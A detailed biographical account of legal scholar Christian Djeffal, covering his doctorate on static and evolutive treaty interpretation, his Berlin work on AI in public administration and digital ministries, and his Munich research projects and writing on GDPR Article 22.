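# The career and research of Christian Djeffal

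## Legal training and the doctorate on treaty interpretation, to 2016

Christian Djeffal is a German legal scholar and Professor of Law, Innovation and Legal Design at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he has worked since July 2019. He studies the relationship between law and new technologies such as artificial intelligence. He came to this subject from international law, in which he wrote his doctorate on how the meaning of treaties changes over time.

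### Education, research stays and clerkship

Djeffal studied law at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich and at University College London, according to his Technical University of Munich profile, *Prof. Dr. Christian Djeffal*. From 2005 to 2009 he held a scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a German foundation for gifted students. He then became a research assistant to Georg Nolte at Humboldt University in Berlin. Nolte, who has been a judge of the International Court of Justice since 2021, supervised his doctorate. Its topic, treaty interpretation, was close to Nolte's own work, which included reports on "treaties over time".

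In *Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation*, the book based on the thesis, Djeffal (2016) recalls four years of work and a series of research visits. According to a speaker's biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the main visits were to the Amsterdam Center for International Law in 2010, and to the Lauterpacht Centre in Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg in 2012.

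He published on treaty interpretation during this period. The list in the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society's *Christian Djeffal, Prof. Dr* begins with a 2011 article on the Iron Rhine arbitration between Belgium and the Netherlands over a railway and an 1839 treaty. A review essay on commentaries on the law of treaties followed in 2013. Two 2014 articles dealt with the legal cultures behind the rule of treaty interpretation and with international lawyers' attitudes to time.

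German lawyers take a first state examination after a university degree and a second after about two years of practical training with courts, public authorities and law firms. Passing the second makes them eligible to become judges or practising lawyers. When the book appeared, Djeffal was doing his practical training at the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt as a law clerk, the usual English term for these trainees. In 2016 he published a short piece on electronic materials in this training.

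The copyright page of Djeffal's *Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation* reads 2016, but the South African bookseller Pentz Books lists the book under 31 December 2015, and a Mexican university library also dates the electronic edition to 2015. The doctorate is older than either edition. In the preface, Djeffal writes that he covered materials up to the end of 2014, and the author's note in the finished volume already mentions the PhD as complete. Where a biography dates the doctorate to 2016, the year is probably that of the book.

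### How a treaty can change while its text stays the same

A treaty between Rome and Carthage protected each other's allies without specifying whether this included later allies. Hugo Grotius, writing in the seventeenth century, limited the treaty to the original allies, even though he generally favoured the current meaning of words. In the eighteenth century, Emer de Vattel generally started from what the parties had meant at the time, but he included the later allies. Djeffal retells the dispute to show that international lawyers have never agreed on the question. The dispute also suggests that a general preference decides little in a concrete case.

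The modern rules of treaty interpretation are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT), the 1969 treaty on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements on interpretation, their later practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. Article 32 adds supplementary means, chiefly the drafting records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty.

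Neither article settles which moment counts. The International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the text, tried to settle it with a provision that had a static half and a dynamic half. Some members wanted to delete one half and some the other, and in the end the Commission dropped the whole provision. Djeffal counts more than twenty views on the question among scholars writing since.

Djeffal's own definitions are narrow. An evolutive interpretation changes the meaning of a treaty while its text stays the same. In a static interpretation, the interpreter considers such a change and rejects it. Both terms describe the result of an interpretation, whatever method the interpreter used. Giving a vague term its first precise meaning is neither evolutive nor static, because there was no earlier meaning to replace.

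Djeffal also distinguishes two kinds of change, which a clause granting rights subject to those in "other treaties" can illustrate. In what he calls contential evolution, the concept itself changes, as it would if lawyers began to count agreements between multinational companies as treaties. In referential evolution, the concept stays the same and only the things it refers to change, as when the clause comes to cover treaties that states signed later.

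### Interpreting a rule of interpretation

To decide whether the VCLT permits evolutive interpretation, one has to interpret the VCLT itself, and Djeffal uses an example to show how this can lead to a regress. In a dispute over the UN Charter, an interpreter turns to Article 31 of the VCLT and finds that its phrase "object and purpose" also needs interpretation. She applies Article 31 to the phrase and looks for later practice on it, but then has to decide whether only the practice of states counts or also that of international organisations. To answer that, she must return to Article 31, and nothing guarantees that the process ends. She can stop it by asserting an answer, but a rival can assert the opposite with equal justification.

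Richard Gardiner, who wrote a standard work on treaty interpretation, had pointed out that the same rules also exist as customary law, outside the treaty. Djeffal thinks this does not solve the problem, because a customary rule can be ambiguous too. Courts avoid the problem by relying on their authority. They cite the rules and apply them, but hardly ever debate how to interpret them. But a scholar who only recorded what courts do would have no basis for criticising them.

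His solution, functional reconstruction, draws on the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished the standpoint of people who follow a rule from that of an observer. Djeffal tries to account for both. He starts with history because the features of a rule are clearest when compared with what came before it. Grotius and his successors built systems of canons meant to lead an interpreter to the parties' assumed intentions. Nineteenth-century authors loosened the canons and looked for the real intentions. The codifiers who followed, especially the drafters of an American model treaty known as the Harvard Draft, listed factors for an interpreter to consider and admitted that the list served to justify a result after the fact.

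The comparison yields what Djeffal calls cardinal cores: features that define the rule and that interpreters consistently observe. There are five.

- Legality: the rule is binding treaty law, whereas many of the old canons were scholars' doctrine.
- Techniques: Article 31 consists of standard types of argument. A consideration enters the process if it fits one of six: ordinary meaning, context, object and purpose, later agreements, later practice, relevant rules.
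- Balancing and weighing: the interpreter sets the admitted arguments against each other and does not deduce the answer from a formula.
- Argumentative weight: the six techniques have much the same force, with perhaps a slight edge for ordinary meaning. An argument from outside Article 31 weighs far less, because whoever uses it must first show that Article 31 leads to no conclusion.
- Openness: interpreters may look well beyond the text, but only at material that relates to the treaty.

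Djeffal calls a disagreement among interpreters about the rule an "interpretative knot" and does not try to resolve it. In his view, an observer can study how the participants argue but cannot settle the disagreement for them. The largest knot concerns the goal of interpretation. Lawyers can read the VCLT as aimed at the parties' intentions, the meaning of the text or the treaty's purpose. The choice matters because lawyers tend to associate intentions with the past and purpose with the present. Interpreters also disagree about whose practice counts, and about whether to establish a treaty's purpose from the drafting records alone or also from current political and economic conditions.

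Djeffal's answer to the thesis question rests on the fact that the techniques draw on material from different times. Drafting records predate the treaty, later practice follows it, and ordinary meaning can be taken from either period. An interpreter who weighs them all may reach a new meaning when new material appears, or may keep the old one. The VCLT contains no preference for either outcome, but it obliges the interpreter to give reasons in a form that other lawyers can check. Djeffal therefore sees it more as a structure for legal argument than as a guide to a meaning hidden in the text. He calls the result "intertemporal openness" and counts it as part of the solution, arguing that lawyers would sooner or later have had to revise any fixed answer.

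Djeffal concedes that readers who want guidance may find this unsatisfactory. His method also has an internal tension. On the open question of whether Article 32 admits old presumptions and maxims, he does recommend an answer, which is that interpreters should use only techniques because only techniques serve the rule's function. This is close to an ordinary purposive reading of Article 32, the sort of move he set out to avoid. In addition, an observer who calls a practice consistent must already have decided whose practice to look at, and that decision is one of Djeffal's own knots.

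### The International Court of Justice and South West Africa

In the second half of the study, Djeffal reviews the decisions of two courts and selects those in which the judges openly addressed a change of meaning or in which the facts allow no other reading. His table lists 25 instances between 1950 and 2010 for the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, of which 16 were evolutive and 9 static. Djeffal (2016) gives the total as 26 in *Thinking about Static and Evolutive Treaty Interpretation*, a post on the publisher's blog.

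The Court offered no argument in six of the nine static decisions, but in only four of the 16 evolutive ones. Judges apparently felt that only evolutive readings needed a justification. The type of treaty mattered less than one might expect, and even border treaties received four evolutive readings, against five static ones. Djeffal himself says the figures are only illustrative, because there are too few cases to prove anything statistically.

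The cases on South West Africa, today's Namibia, show how the Court's stance shifted. After the First World War, South Africa governed the former German colony under a mandate, an agreement with the League of Nations that let the League supervise its administration. When the League dissolved in 1946, it was unclear who could hold South Africa to its obligations.

In 1950 the ICJ advised that the mandate continued and that the UN General Assembly should take over the supervision. The ordinary meaning of the texts counted against this, since no provision transferred the task. The Court relied instead on the purpose of the mandate system, the UN Charter, and what the League's Assembly and the General Assembly had done in the meantime. It changed the content of the mandate without admitting it. Djeffal finds this typical of the early years, a period of "peaceful coexistence" in which the judges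 professed a static approach but practised evolutionary interpretation without saying so. In a 1952 case about American consular rights in Morocco, they used both approaches in one judgment. They read the word "dispute" in an 1836 treaty as people had understood it then, but interpreted a clause promising equal treatment with other nations according to present circumstances. Lawyers now widely treat the case as a landmark of static interpretation.

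The coexistence broke down when Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa. The mandate allowed a suit by "another Member of the League of Nations", but the League no longer existed. In 1962 the Court held by eight votes to seven that the two states could still sue. It accepted that the ordinary meaning of the phrase did not support this, but gave more weight to purpose, context and an agreement in the League's Assembly. In the second phase, in 1966, the judges split evenly and President Percy Spender decided the case with his casting vote. The Court now held that Ethiopia and Liberia had access to it but no right of their own under the mandate. The judges interpreted the mandate from the standpoint of the time when the mandates began, and refused to consider what the parties might have wanted had they foreseen the end of the League. Djeffal calls this an extremely static stance.

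Five years later, in an opinion for the Security Council, the Court reversed its approach again, this time openly. The League's founding treaty referred to the "well-being and development" of peoples and to a "sacred trust". These concepts, the judges wrote, "were not static, but were by definition evolutionary", and the parties must be "deemed to have accepted them as such". Djeffal reads the passage as a compromise between two camps of judges. It starts from the parties' intentions in 1919, as one camp demanded, and then treats the parties as having agreed that the meaning could change, which the other camp needed. The judges did not really explain how they recognise a term that is evolutionary by definition, so they seem free to choose which terms qualify.

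Later cases built on the compromise. In 1978 the Court decided that Greece had used a "generic term" in a reservation, and presumed that its meaning would follow the development of the law. In 2009 it held that Costa Rica's 1858 right to navigate the San Juan river for purposes of commerce (*comercio*) extends to carrying tourists. The judges added that an interpreter may presume an intention to let a term evolve. Djeffal considers this a larger step than it looks, because judges no longer have to find that intention.

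Djeffal sorts such findings by three indicators. One of them, power, concerns which actors a court bases its interpretation on. Judges control the use of generic terms and presumed intentions, while later practice depends mostly on the states. In 2009 the majority did not rely on later practice, although Judge Leonid Skotnikov showed that it led to the same result. Djeffal thought that such a pattern, if it continued, would mean more power for the Court.

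Perception concerns how far a court considers factors outside the law. In 1966 the ICJ majority refused to derive rights from humanitarian considerations alone. But in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a system of locks on the Danube, the Court cited new scientific insight and a growing awareness of environmental risk as reasons to take account of new standards under a 1977 treaty.

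The remaining indicator is pace, the speed at which a court lets the law change. Djeffal takes the idea from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who holds that modern societies keep accelerating. Djeffal reasons that if the digital revolution speeds society up further, evolutive interpretation may become a more common way to adapt the law.

### An "aging activist" in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights started out by treating its treaty's meaning as able to change over time, an approach the ICJ adopted only slowly. In *Tyrer*, a 1978 judgment about birching as a court-ordered punishment on the Isle of Man, it called the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. Since then the Court has looked for ways to restrain itself, which is why Djeffal calls it an "aging activist" in the chapter title. He identifies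 fourteen limits that judges or scholars have proposed, including the doctrine that the Court must not create new rights.

In the Strasbourg decisions that Djeffal examined, object and purpose ranks fifth among the techniques of interpretation, behind context, later practice, relevant rules and ordinary meaning, although many lawyers describe the judges as led by the purpose of the Convention. The Court mostly justified change by what the states themselves had done or agreed, and so left them much of the power to start or stop it. However, the ranking may understate the role of purpose. Djeffal suspects that the judges sometimes used the other techniques in a way that furthered it, and speaks of "aconsensual consensualism".

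He also finds that the Court applies its "living instrument" doctrine to two different activities. Sometimes it gives a term in the Convention a new meaning. At other times it keeps the existing meaning but weighs the interests in the case afresh, for instance when deciding whether a measure was proportionate. *Christine Goodwin*, a 2002 judgment on the legal recognition of transsexual people, belongs to the second group. The Court had rejected comparable claims in 1986, 1990 and 1998, but now declared that the question no longer needed time to become clearer. Djeffal observes that the judges admit any kind of consideration when balancing interests, whereas they usually tie social change to a legal rule when interpreting the Convention.

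Judges on the Court disagree about whether a right can also evolve to protect less than before. Djeffal found one decision in which this happened, *McVeigh* of 1981, by the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did. The only legal barrier he sees is *jus cogens*, the small group of rules from which no state may depart.

### Bjorge and the parties' intentions

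Eirik Bjorge published a rival account, *The Evolutionary Interpretation of Treaties*, in 2014, which Djeffal cites. Both deny that evolutionary interpretation is a special method and derive it from the ordinary means of interpretation. But for Bjorge those means serve one goal, to establish the intention of the parties, understood objectively from what they wrote and did, so a treaty evolves where they meant it to. Djeffal thinks nobody can settle the goal of interpretation for all interpreters.

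The ICJ's own wording supports Bjorge, since even in 2009 the judges began from the parties' common intention. Djeffal can answer that real intention differs from presumed intention. If a court may presume that the drafters of 1858 wanted the meaning of "commerce" to evolve, then "intention" may be little more than a name for the outcome of weighing the arguments. A defender of Bjorge can reply that lawyers always infer intention from words and circumstances, so there is nothing suspicious about a presumption. The disagreement would matter most if good evidence showed that the drafters expected a fixed meaning. That evidence ought to be decisive on an account based on intention, but on Djeffal's account it is one argument among several, and a competent court could find that others outweigh it.

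*Evolutionary interpretation and international law*, a later collective volume with a foreword by Gabrielle Marceau, includes chapters by both Djeffal and Bjorge. Djeffal's is an "interpreter's guide" to solving such problems under the VCLT, and Bjorge's has "the intention of the parties" in its title.

In 2016 Djeffal wrote a chapter on whether national courts may interpret the European Convention on Human Rights evolutively, for a book that Nolte edited with Helmut Aust. According to the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, he lectured on his thesis in Paris that May and presented his findings on the European Court of Human Rights in Florence in June. By then he had also begun to write about the law of IT security, and he later turned to digital government.

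## From international law to digital government in Berlin, 2016 to 2019

Djeffal worked at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, which studies how digital technologies change society. He was part of its research group "Global Constitutionalism and the Internet" under Ingolf Pernice, a scholar of European constitutional law at Humboldt University. During these years his main subject changed from treaties to the digital state.

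### Work at the institute

"Coordinator" is the safer title for Djeffal's role in the research area, although some biographies describe him as its head. According to his Technical University of Munich profile, he coordinated the area under Pernice and led the project on digital public administration. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society itself lists him as project manager, coordinator and associated researcher, and a newspaper byline from September 2017 also gives his title as coordinator.

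According to HIIG's *The Digital Administrative State*, the project began in 2013, before Djeffal worked on it, and Osvaldo Saldías wrote most of its early publications, several of them on Brazil and Chile. The researchers cared less about how authorities introduce new technology than about how it affects public institutions, for example their ability to provide health care, fight corruption or give people access to justice. They drew on several disciplines but started from legal analysis.

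In December 2016 Djeffal held a workshop with Pernice and Julian Hölzel on the step from "e-government" to "smart government". In February 2017 he and Hölzel organised a session with Robin Tech on connected devices and trust in health care. Hölzel and Jörg Pohle both helped to launch a project on digital identity and citizenship in Europe in August 2018. That October Djeffal organised a transatlantic conference on cybersecurity and privacy with Pernice and Pohle.

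### From website security to artificial intelligence

Djeffal changed subjects gradually. In 2015 he published an article on Germany's IT Security Act and the duty it placed on providers of online services to secure their websites. In 2016 he wrote for an international law blog about cybersecurity and the internet of things (physical objects with sensors and network connections). He also continued to write about international law, and his publication list for 2019 includes a chapter on consensus and evolutive interpretation at the European Court of Human Rights.

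In 2017 Djeffal published two papers on how the internet of things would affect public administration. One appeared in *Deutsches Verwaltungsblatt*, a journal of administrative law. Its ideas that law can do more than restrict technology and that automation could make administration more humane recur in his later writings on AI. The other, an HIIG discussion paper, names constitution, statute, organisation and strategy in its subtitle as the routes to smart government. This looks like an early version of the list he later applied to AI.

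In 2018 he wrote a report on AI in public administration for the National E-Government Competence Center (NEGZ), a German network on digital administration, and a handbook chapter on the same subject. That year he also gave a training course on the topic for managers at Berlin's academy for public administration and a talk to municipal job centres. According to the summary of the podcast *Smart bureaucracy?* (Djeffal, 2019), he believed that AI could save administrations money and resources, which they could use to serve citizens better.

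### Artificial intelligence as a research question

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the working paper for the handbook, Djeffal (2018) defines artificial intelligence as the research question of how technical systems can solve problems on their own. He adopts a working definition by Klaus Mainzer and finds the same idea in the 1955 funding proposal that coined the term. At various times people have mistaken one answer to the question for AI itself. They did so with decision trees and with expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and in 2018 they were doing so with machine learning. Djeffal considered the question still open because nobody had built a system that could solve every kind of problem.

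This definition leaves open both the method and the purpose of AI, so a lawyer cannot say in general how AI affects data protection, for example. One program may gather public data and build profiles of people, while another learns a user's privacy preferences and enforces them on social networks. Djeffal also contrasts neural networks that learn from personal data with generative adversarial networks, which produce new data by setting two networks against each other, and which he thinks can do without personal data. This example is less convincing, because generative adversarial networks also learn from examples, and these can include personal data such as photographs of people.

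The paper describes many uses in German-speaking administrations. In Germany, the police systems Precobs and SKALA estimated burglary risk by area and displayed it on heat maps for planning patrols. Swiss authorities used DyRiAS and Octagon to give violent offenders risk scores, which helped the authorities decide whom to approach with a warning. Tax offices used software to select which taxpayers had to submit receipts. At borders, EasyPASS compared travellers' faces with their passports. Police were testing face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, and Mannheim was testing cameras meant to detect movements such as hitting or falling.

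Other systems dealt with the public more directly. Traffic control systems on major roads set speed limits and overtaking bans, which are legally binding administrative acts. Berlin, Bonn and Krefeld were trying out chatbots, and robots in a Ludwigsburg citizens' office and the Cologne city library showed visitors where to go. Djeffal separates automation, in which a machine takes over a task, from augmentation, in which it gives an official new abilities. All these descriptions date from before the spread of large language models, and several of the systems were only trials at the time.

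### Why design decides

Djeffal explains his main thesis by comparing AI to electricity. People can generate electricity from lignite or from sunlight, with very different effects on the environment, and they can use it to run medical equipment or an electric chair. He argues that the opportunities and risks of AI likewise depend on how people develop it, what they use it for and how they fit it into an institution, so what an AI-supported administration becomes depends on how people design it.

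Djeffal thinks the state has more influence over this than it may realise. An authority that writes requirements and award criteria into its contracts can set standards for a whole market, and countries have achieved higher standards by pooling their IT purchases. The state can also involve citizens in development and try systems out on a small scale, for which German federalism and local self-government may be an advantage. He also argues for openness on democratic grounds, because AI gives the administration more power.

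Procedures and staff are part of the design. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right to have certain automated decisions reviewed. A review is of little use unless an official can understand and criticise what the system did. Authorities therefore have to train their staff and may need special units for the task.

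Djeffal's example of failure is a debt recovery scheme at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency. In 2018 he cited it briefly as automation that was supposed to cut costs but raised them. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance* (Djeffal, 2020) gives the details. An algorithm compared records about citizens and contacted people by letter and text message when it found contradictions. Anyone who did not object received a demand for payment. The algorithm made many obvious errors, and vulnerable people suffered most. The number of proceedings rose to as much as 50 times the previous level. The agency could no longer answer all the enquiries, so it hired temporary workers and passed telephone contact to a private call centre.

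The damage came from a simple comparison of data, which supports Djeffal's view that a system's purpose and setting matter more than its sophistication. But he concedes that the path technical development has taken has made some risks typical. People cannot easily inspect the decision models that neural networks develop, and unrepresentative training data can lead to discrimination. An authority that buys a finished system takes on these risks. The thesis is therefore most persuasive for authorities with the money and expertise to specify what they want, and less so for a small town choosing between existing products.

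### Five means of steering AI in government

Djeffal also considered how a state can influence the design of AI. He spoke about "normative guidelines" for AI in administration at a Berlin conference in November 2017, published them in German in 2018, and reworked them in English for the 2020 chapter, by which time he was in Munich.

The chapter begins by contrasting ethical and political framings of AI. People who treat AI as an ethical question look to experts, who are supposed to discover what is right, while those who treat it as a political question look to elected decision-makers, who could decide otherwise and have to answer for their choice. Debates about AI use both framings, but Djeffal points out that calling something ethical moves it outside politics.

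He then discusses five means of steering the technology: law, technology itself, organisation, strategies and visions.

Djeffal describes three functions of law, which he summed up in German as *Grund, Grenze und Gestaltung* (reason, limit and design). Law can give the state a reason to use technology. The UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, for instance, obliges states to promote assistive devices. Djeffal suggests that the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights could require authorities to use algorithms where these are much faster and better. Law also sets limits, and it can shape technology during development, as when data protection law requires systems to be designed to protect privacy.

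His most detailed legal example is § 35a of the German Code of Administrative Procedure, which allows an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act under two conditions. First, a legal provision must permit it, so that each use is based on a decision of parliament. Second, the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is a choice of whether and how to act, while a margin of appreciation is the power of an expert body to judge whether legal requirements are met, as in the assessment of civil servants.

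Traffic control systems do not fit this rule because they already choose speed limits, and so exercise discretion on behalf of the state. Lawyers deal with this conflict by treating the provision on traffic signs as a special rule that takes precedence over § 35a. Djeffal notes that no court had tested this solution. He thinks that allowing or forbidding automated discretion is not enough, and that the law would also have to give guidance on how to protect people's rights when a machine exercises it. He adds that where old law leaves a gap, the legislature can pass new rules, or courts and authorities can develop the law through evolutive interpretation, the subject of his doctorate.

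Djeffal argues that existing technology can shape how later technology develops, because programmers build on existing architectures, program libraries and data sets. His example is a particularly representative speech recognition data set that the Mozilla Foundation made freely available. Developers who train their systems on it carry that representativeness into the next generation of products.

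Under organisation, Djeffal describes the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which Germany's transport minister set up. The ministry based further measures and legislative proposals on the commission's report. Djeffal considers compliance during design more important than later supervision by a watchdog. His contrast between ethics and politics applies to such commissions, because their experts have no democratic mandate and their advice gains one only when a ministry or parliament adopts it.

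A strategy states a goal and the resources for reaching it. AI can be the object of a strategy, as in the national plans of China and Germany, or a tool for carrying one out. Djeffal's example of AI as a tool is Berlin's smart city strategy, which includes intelligent applications of the internet of things. City governments use such plans to pursue aims like environmental protection or a better quality of life.

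Visions, or *Leitbilder*, are concepts that influence how people see an issue. The German government created one for manufacturing with the term "Industry 4.0". Djeffal found no comparable vision for AI in Germany or Europe and proposed starting from a sentence in the constitution of Bremen: "Man is higher than technology and machine." The drafters added it after the Second World War with industrialisation in mind, and the courts had not yet applied it when Djeffal wrote.

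The five means differ greatly in how binding they are. An administrative act that violates § 35a is unlawful, whereas an authority can ignore a vision without legal consequences. Djeffal does not rank the means, so the list is more useful for finding where a government could intervene than for deciding what it should do when two of them conflict, such as a strategy of rapid automation and a legal limit.

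### One digital ministry or fifteen

A few days before the German election of September 2017, Djeffal applied his ideas about organisation to the federal government. The Free Democrats (FDP) wanted a ministry for digital affairs, while the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party preferred a minister of state in the Chancellery and a cabinet committee. In *Deutschland braucht nicht ein Digitalministerium, sondern viele!* ("Germany needs not one digital ministry but many!"), published in the online edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Djeffal (2017) argued against the single ministry. The print version of the same day, which HIIG (2017) keeps on its website, was titled "Create 15 digital ministries". The fifteen were the 14 existing ministries and the Chancellery.

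Djeffal argued that there is no separate "cyberspace" for one ministry to govern. Decisions about cyberwar require the defence ministry's expertise, and digital administration is hard to separate from the interior ministry's other administrative reforms. Poland had a digital ministry, but it dealt mainly with broadband and digital administration. Djeffal warned that a single ministry would either cover only part of the field or exhaust its capacity coordinating the others. He compared digital policy to the constitution, which every ministry has to uphold in its own area.

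He admitted that some questions, such as privacy and IT security, need a common strategy, and he found the Christian Democrats' plan interesting. But he preferred a three-part structure. The cabinet would meet as a strategic centre for IT, as the whole Japanese government regularly met as a digital council. An independent agency, modelled partly on British and Australian ones, would develop urgently needed services and experiment with new technology. It would also coordinate a network of experts who would advise the government continuously instead of writing reports for publicity.

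The idea of a single digital ministry came back in later coalition talks. When the Social Democrats, Greens and FDP negotiated in 2021, Gerhard Hammerschmid of the Hertie School, a university of governance in Berlin, cited a comparative study that had found no evidence that such a ministry had a positive effect. By 2025 supporters were in a stronger position. *Deutschland braucht jetzt ein Digitalministerium* (2025), a press release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported that 71 percent of Germans favoured a digital ministry. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, promised that one would bring clear responsibilities at no extra cost.

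On 6 April 2025, Djeffal and Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, contributed to a media piece on whether a digital ministry makes sense. TUM lists the piece by title and date but does not summarize either man's position, so the entry does not show whether Djeffal still held his 2017 view.

Within days, the Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats agreed to create a digital ministry under Christian Democratic leadership, according to heise online's *Digital policy*. Karsten Wildberger, the head of the company that owns the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, became Germany's first digital minister. Euronews (2025) reported that the new ministry took over AI policy from the justice ministry and would probably organise supervision under the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The ministry also says it will manage all federal IT (BMDS, *The Ministry*).

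Djeffal had advised against this concentration, although a body that pushes digital projects forward has something in common with the agency he proposed. Early assessments are mixed. Maier (2026) reported in *Digitalisierung in Deutschland*, under a headline about slow progress, that Wildberger gave a positive account of the modernisation agenda in June 2026, while the Left party criticised cuts to workers' rights. When the ministry took stock again in October, Bitkom (2026) quoted Wintergerst as calling a modern, digital administration a precondition for people's trust in the state. Neither reaction is much help in testing Djeffal's 2017 prediction. That would require knowing whether the other ministries still treat digital policy as their own task or now leave it to Wildberger.

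## The Munich professorship and its collaborations, 2019 to 2024

In July 2019 Djeffal became tenure-track assistant professor of Law, Science and Technology at TUM. According to TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), he worked at the TUM School of Governance and the Munich Center for Technology in Society. The center specialised in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how technology and society shape each other. Djeffal had argued in Berlin that the effects of AI depend on how people design it, and in Munich he worked more closely with people who build technology or study how others build it.

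### A lawyer in science and technology studies

Djeffal used an STS approach in a project on an app for communicating health claims. STS researchers often watch engineers at work and ask why a product takes the form it does, whereas a technology that turns up in a legal case is normally already finished. The project ran from January 2020 to December 2021 with money from EIT Food, the EU's food innovation network. His partners included the British Nutrition Foundation and the linguist Rodney Jones of the University of Reading. According to TUM, the researchers followed the app's development ethnographically, by observing the people involved, and devised ways for the public to take part.

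Djeffal gave his inaugural lecture, "Constitutional Technology", on 7 November 2019, according to TUM's *List of Events* (2022). It covered human rights, the rule of law and democracy in the digital age. Doctoral topics in his group ranged well beyond those of an ordinary law chair. Akanksha Bisoyi studies how the rule of law can guide the design of distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. Mariya Dzhimova, who has since left, studied how artists turn virtual reality into an art form.

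He also kept his ties to public administration. The members of the NEGZ elected him to its board in 2019, and he now chairs its committee for research and projects. The network funded one of his first Munich projects, on AI translation software for public authorities, from September 2019 to December 2020. According to TUM, the clients for his AI training courses have included the employers' confederation BDA and the trade union federation DGB.

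The name of Djeffal's post has changed since 2019. It was still "Law, Science and Technology" in the Technical University of Munich (TUM) list of events in July 2022, and in the introduction to an IEAI interview with him, which TUM's *Reflections on AI* (2022) dates to 24 November 2022. The present name, Law, Innovation and Legal Design, is therefore probably more recent. Legal design applies designers' methods to legal problems, texts and institutions. His TUM profile gives his title simply as professor, but *Das Team*, a TUM staff page, lists the new name with his old title of tenure-track assistant professor. Neither page mentions a promotion, so his present rank is uncertain.

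### Projects with engineers, media scholars and lawyers

Coding Public Value, which ran from January 2020 to March 2023, brought together the widest range of disciplines. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation funded it. Djeffal led it with the STS scholar Jan-Hendrik Passoth, the software engineer Daniel Mendez, the communication researcher Hans-Bernd Brosius and the media lawyer Wolfgang Schulz. They asked how developers can translate the duties of public-service media into software requirements and quality tests. A broadcaster that must offer a range of views, for example, may need a different recommendation system from a company that wants people to keep watching. The team also asked how a broadcaster needs to be organised to run such software.

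Djeffal and Mark Findlay, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, studied how contact tracing and other technologies for controlling COVID-19 could be effective and still respect privacy and the rule of law. The IEAI funded the project from September 2020 to September 2021. That November the two men discussed the subject at an online roundtable with Julinda Beqiraj and Stefanie Urchs, which TUM organised with Findlay's university and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.

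REMODE, a project on social media, began in July 2022. Daan Herpers ran it and Djeffal was principal investigator. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create, such as the spread of hate speech or recommendations that draw young people into self-destructive behaviour. Herpers and Djeffal wanted to develop a method and tools that would let users help assess these risks and design remedies. TUM calls this a "participatory risk governance method" on its project page but a "participatory certification mechanism" in its research portal, so the plan may have changed. TUM also lists different end dates, 30 September 2023 in the portal and 31 June, which is not a real date, on the project page.

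In the NLawP project, which ran from January 2023 to December 2025, Djeffal and the computer scientist Florian Matthes examined what language technology could do for the legal sector, including whether it could make access to justice easier. They planned to map existing applications, show which design choices improve the applications' ethical, legal and social effects, and then study how the sector could share and manage the data it needs. The project description lists BERT and GPT-3 as recent advances, so the applicants probably wrote it before ChatGPT made language models familiar to most lawyers.

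TUM names no funder for REMODE or NLawP, and for all four projects it describes the plans without reporting findings.

### Two ways of advising developers

The RechTech project addressed how lawyers and developers work together. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded it from March 2021 to February 2024. Djeffal wanted to know whether law can be a resource for designers as well as a constraint on them, and the project tested two forms of legal advice.

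One kind of advice helps developers build a product that complies with the law. The other supports innovation that starts from an ethical, legal or social goal, with the technology chosen to serve it. For a care robot, the first kind might cover who is liable if the machine injures a patient. With the second, developers might start from the patient's right to decide about her own life and look for ways a robot could support it. Djeffal had drawn a similar distinction in Berlin between law as a limit on technology and law as a reason to develop it.

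The plan was to try out each form of advice, reflect on what happened, improve it and try again. The plan does not specify how the researchers would measure success, which matters because a team that asks for legal advice may already care about the law more than most. Djeffal also discussed the work in public, holding an online event in March 2022 with Arne Berger and Sabine Maasen on what law and design can learn from each other, and speaking in June at a workshop on liability for nursing robots.

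### Article 22 GDPR as a rule about design

Projects like these depend on developers who want to involve a lawyer. In a 2020 article on Article 22 of the GDPR, Djeffal argues that the law already obliges some developers to consider legal values during design.

This article of the regulation applies, for instance, when a bank's software rejects an online loan application without any employee looking at it. Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Paragraph 2 makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. These exceptions require measures to protect the person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask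 for a human to intervene, state her view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as health data.

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) begins with history, as his doctorate did, and traces the rule to a French data protection act of 1978. Journalists had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link all its data on citizens through a single identifier. The government's bill banned fully automated decisions by courts and authorities. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and barred judges from basing a decision even partly on an automated personality profile. French legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States, but the machines they were regulating did not yet exist in France. They feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

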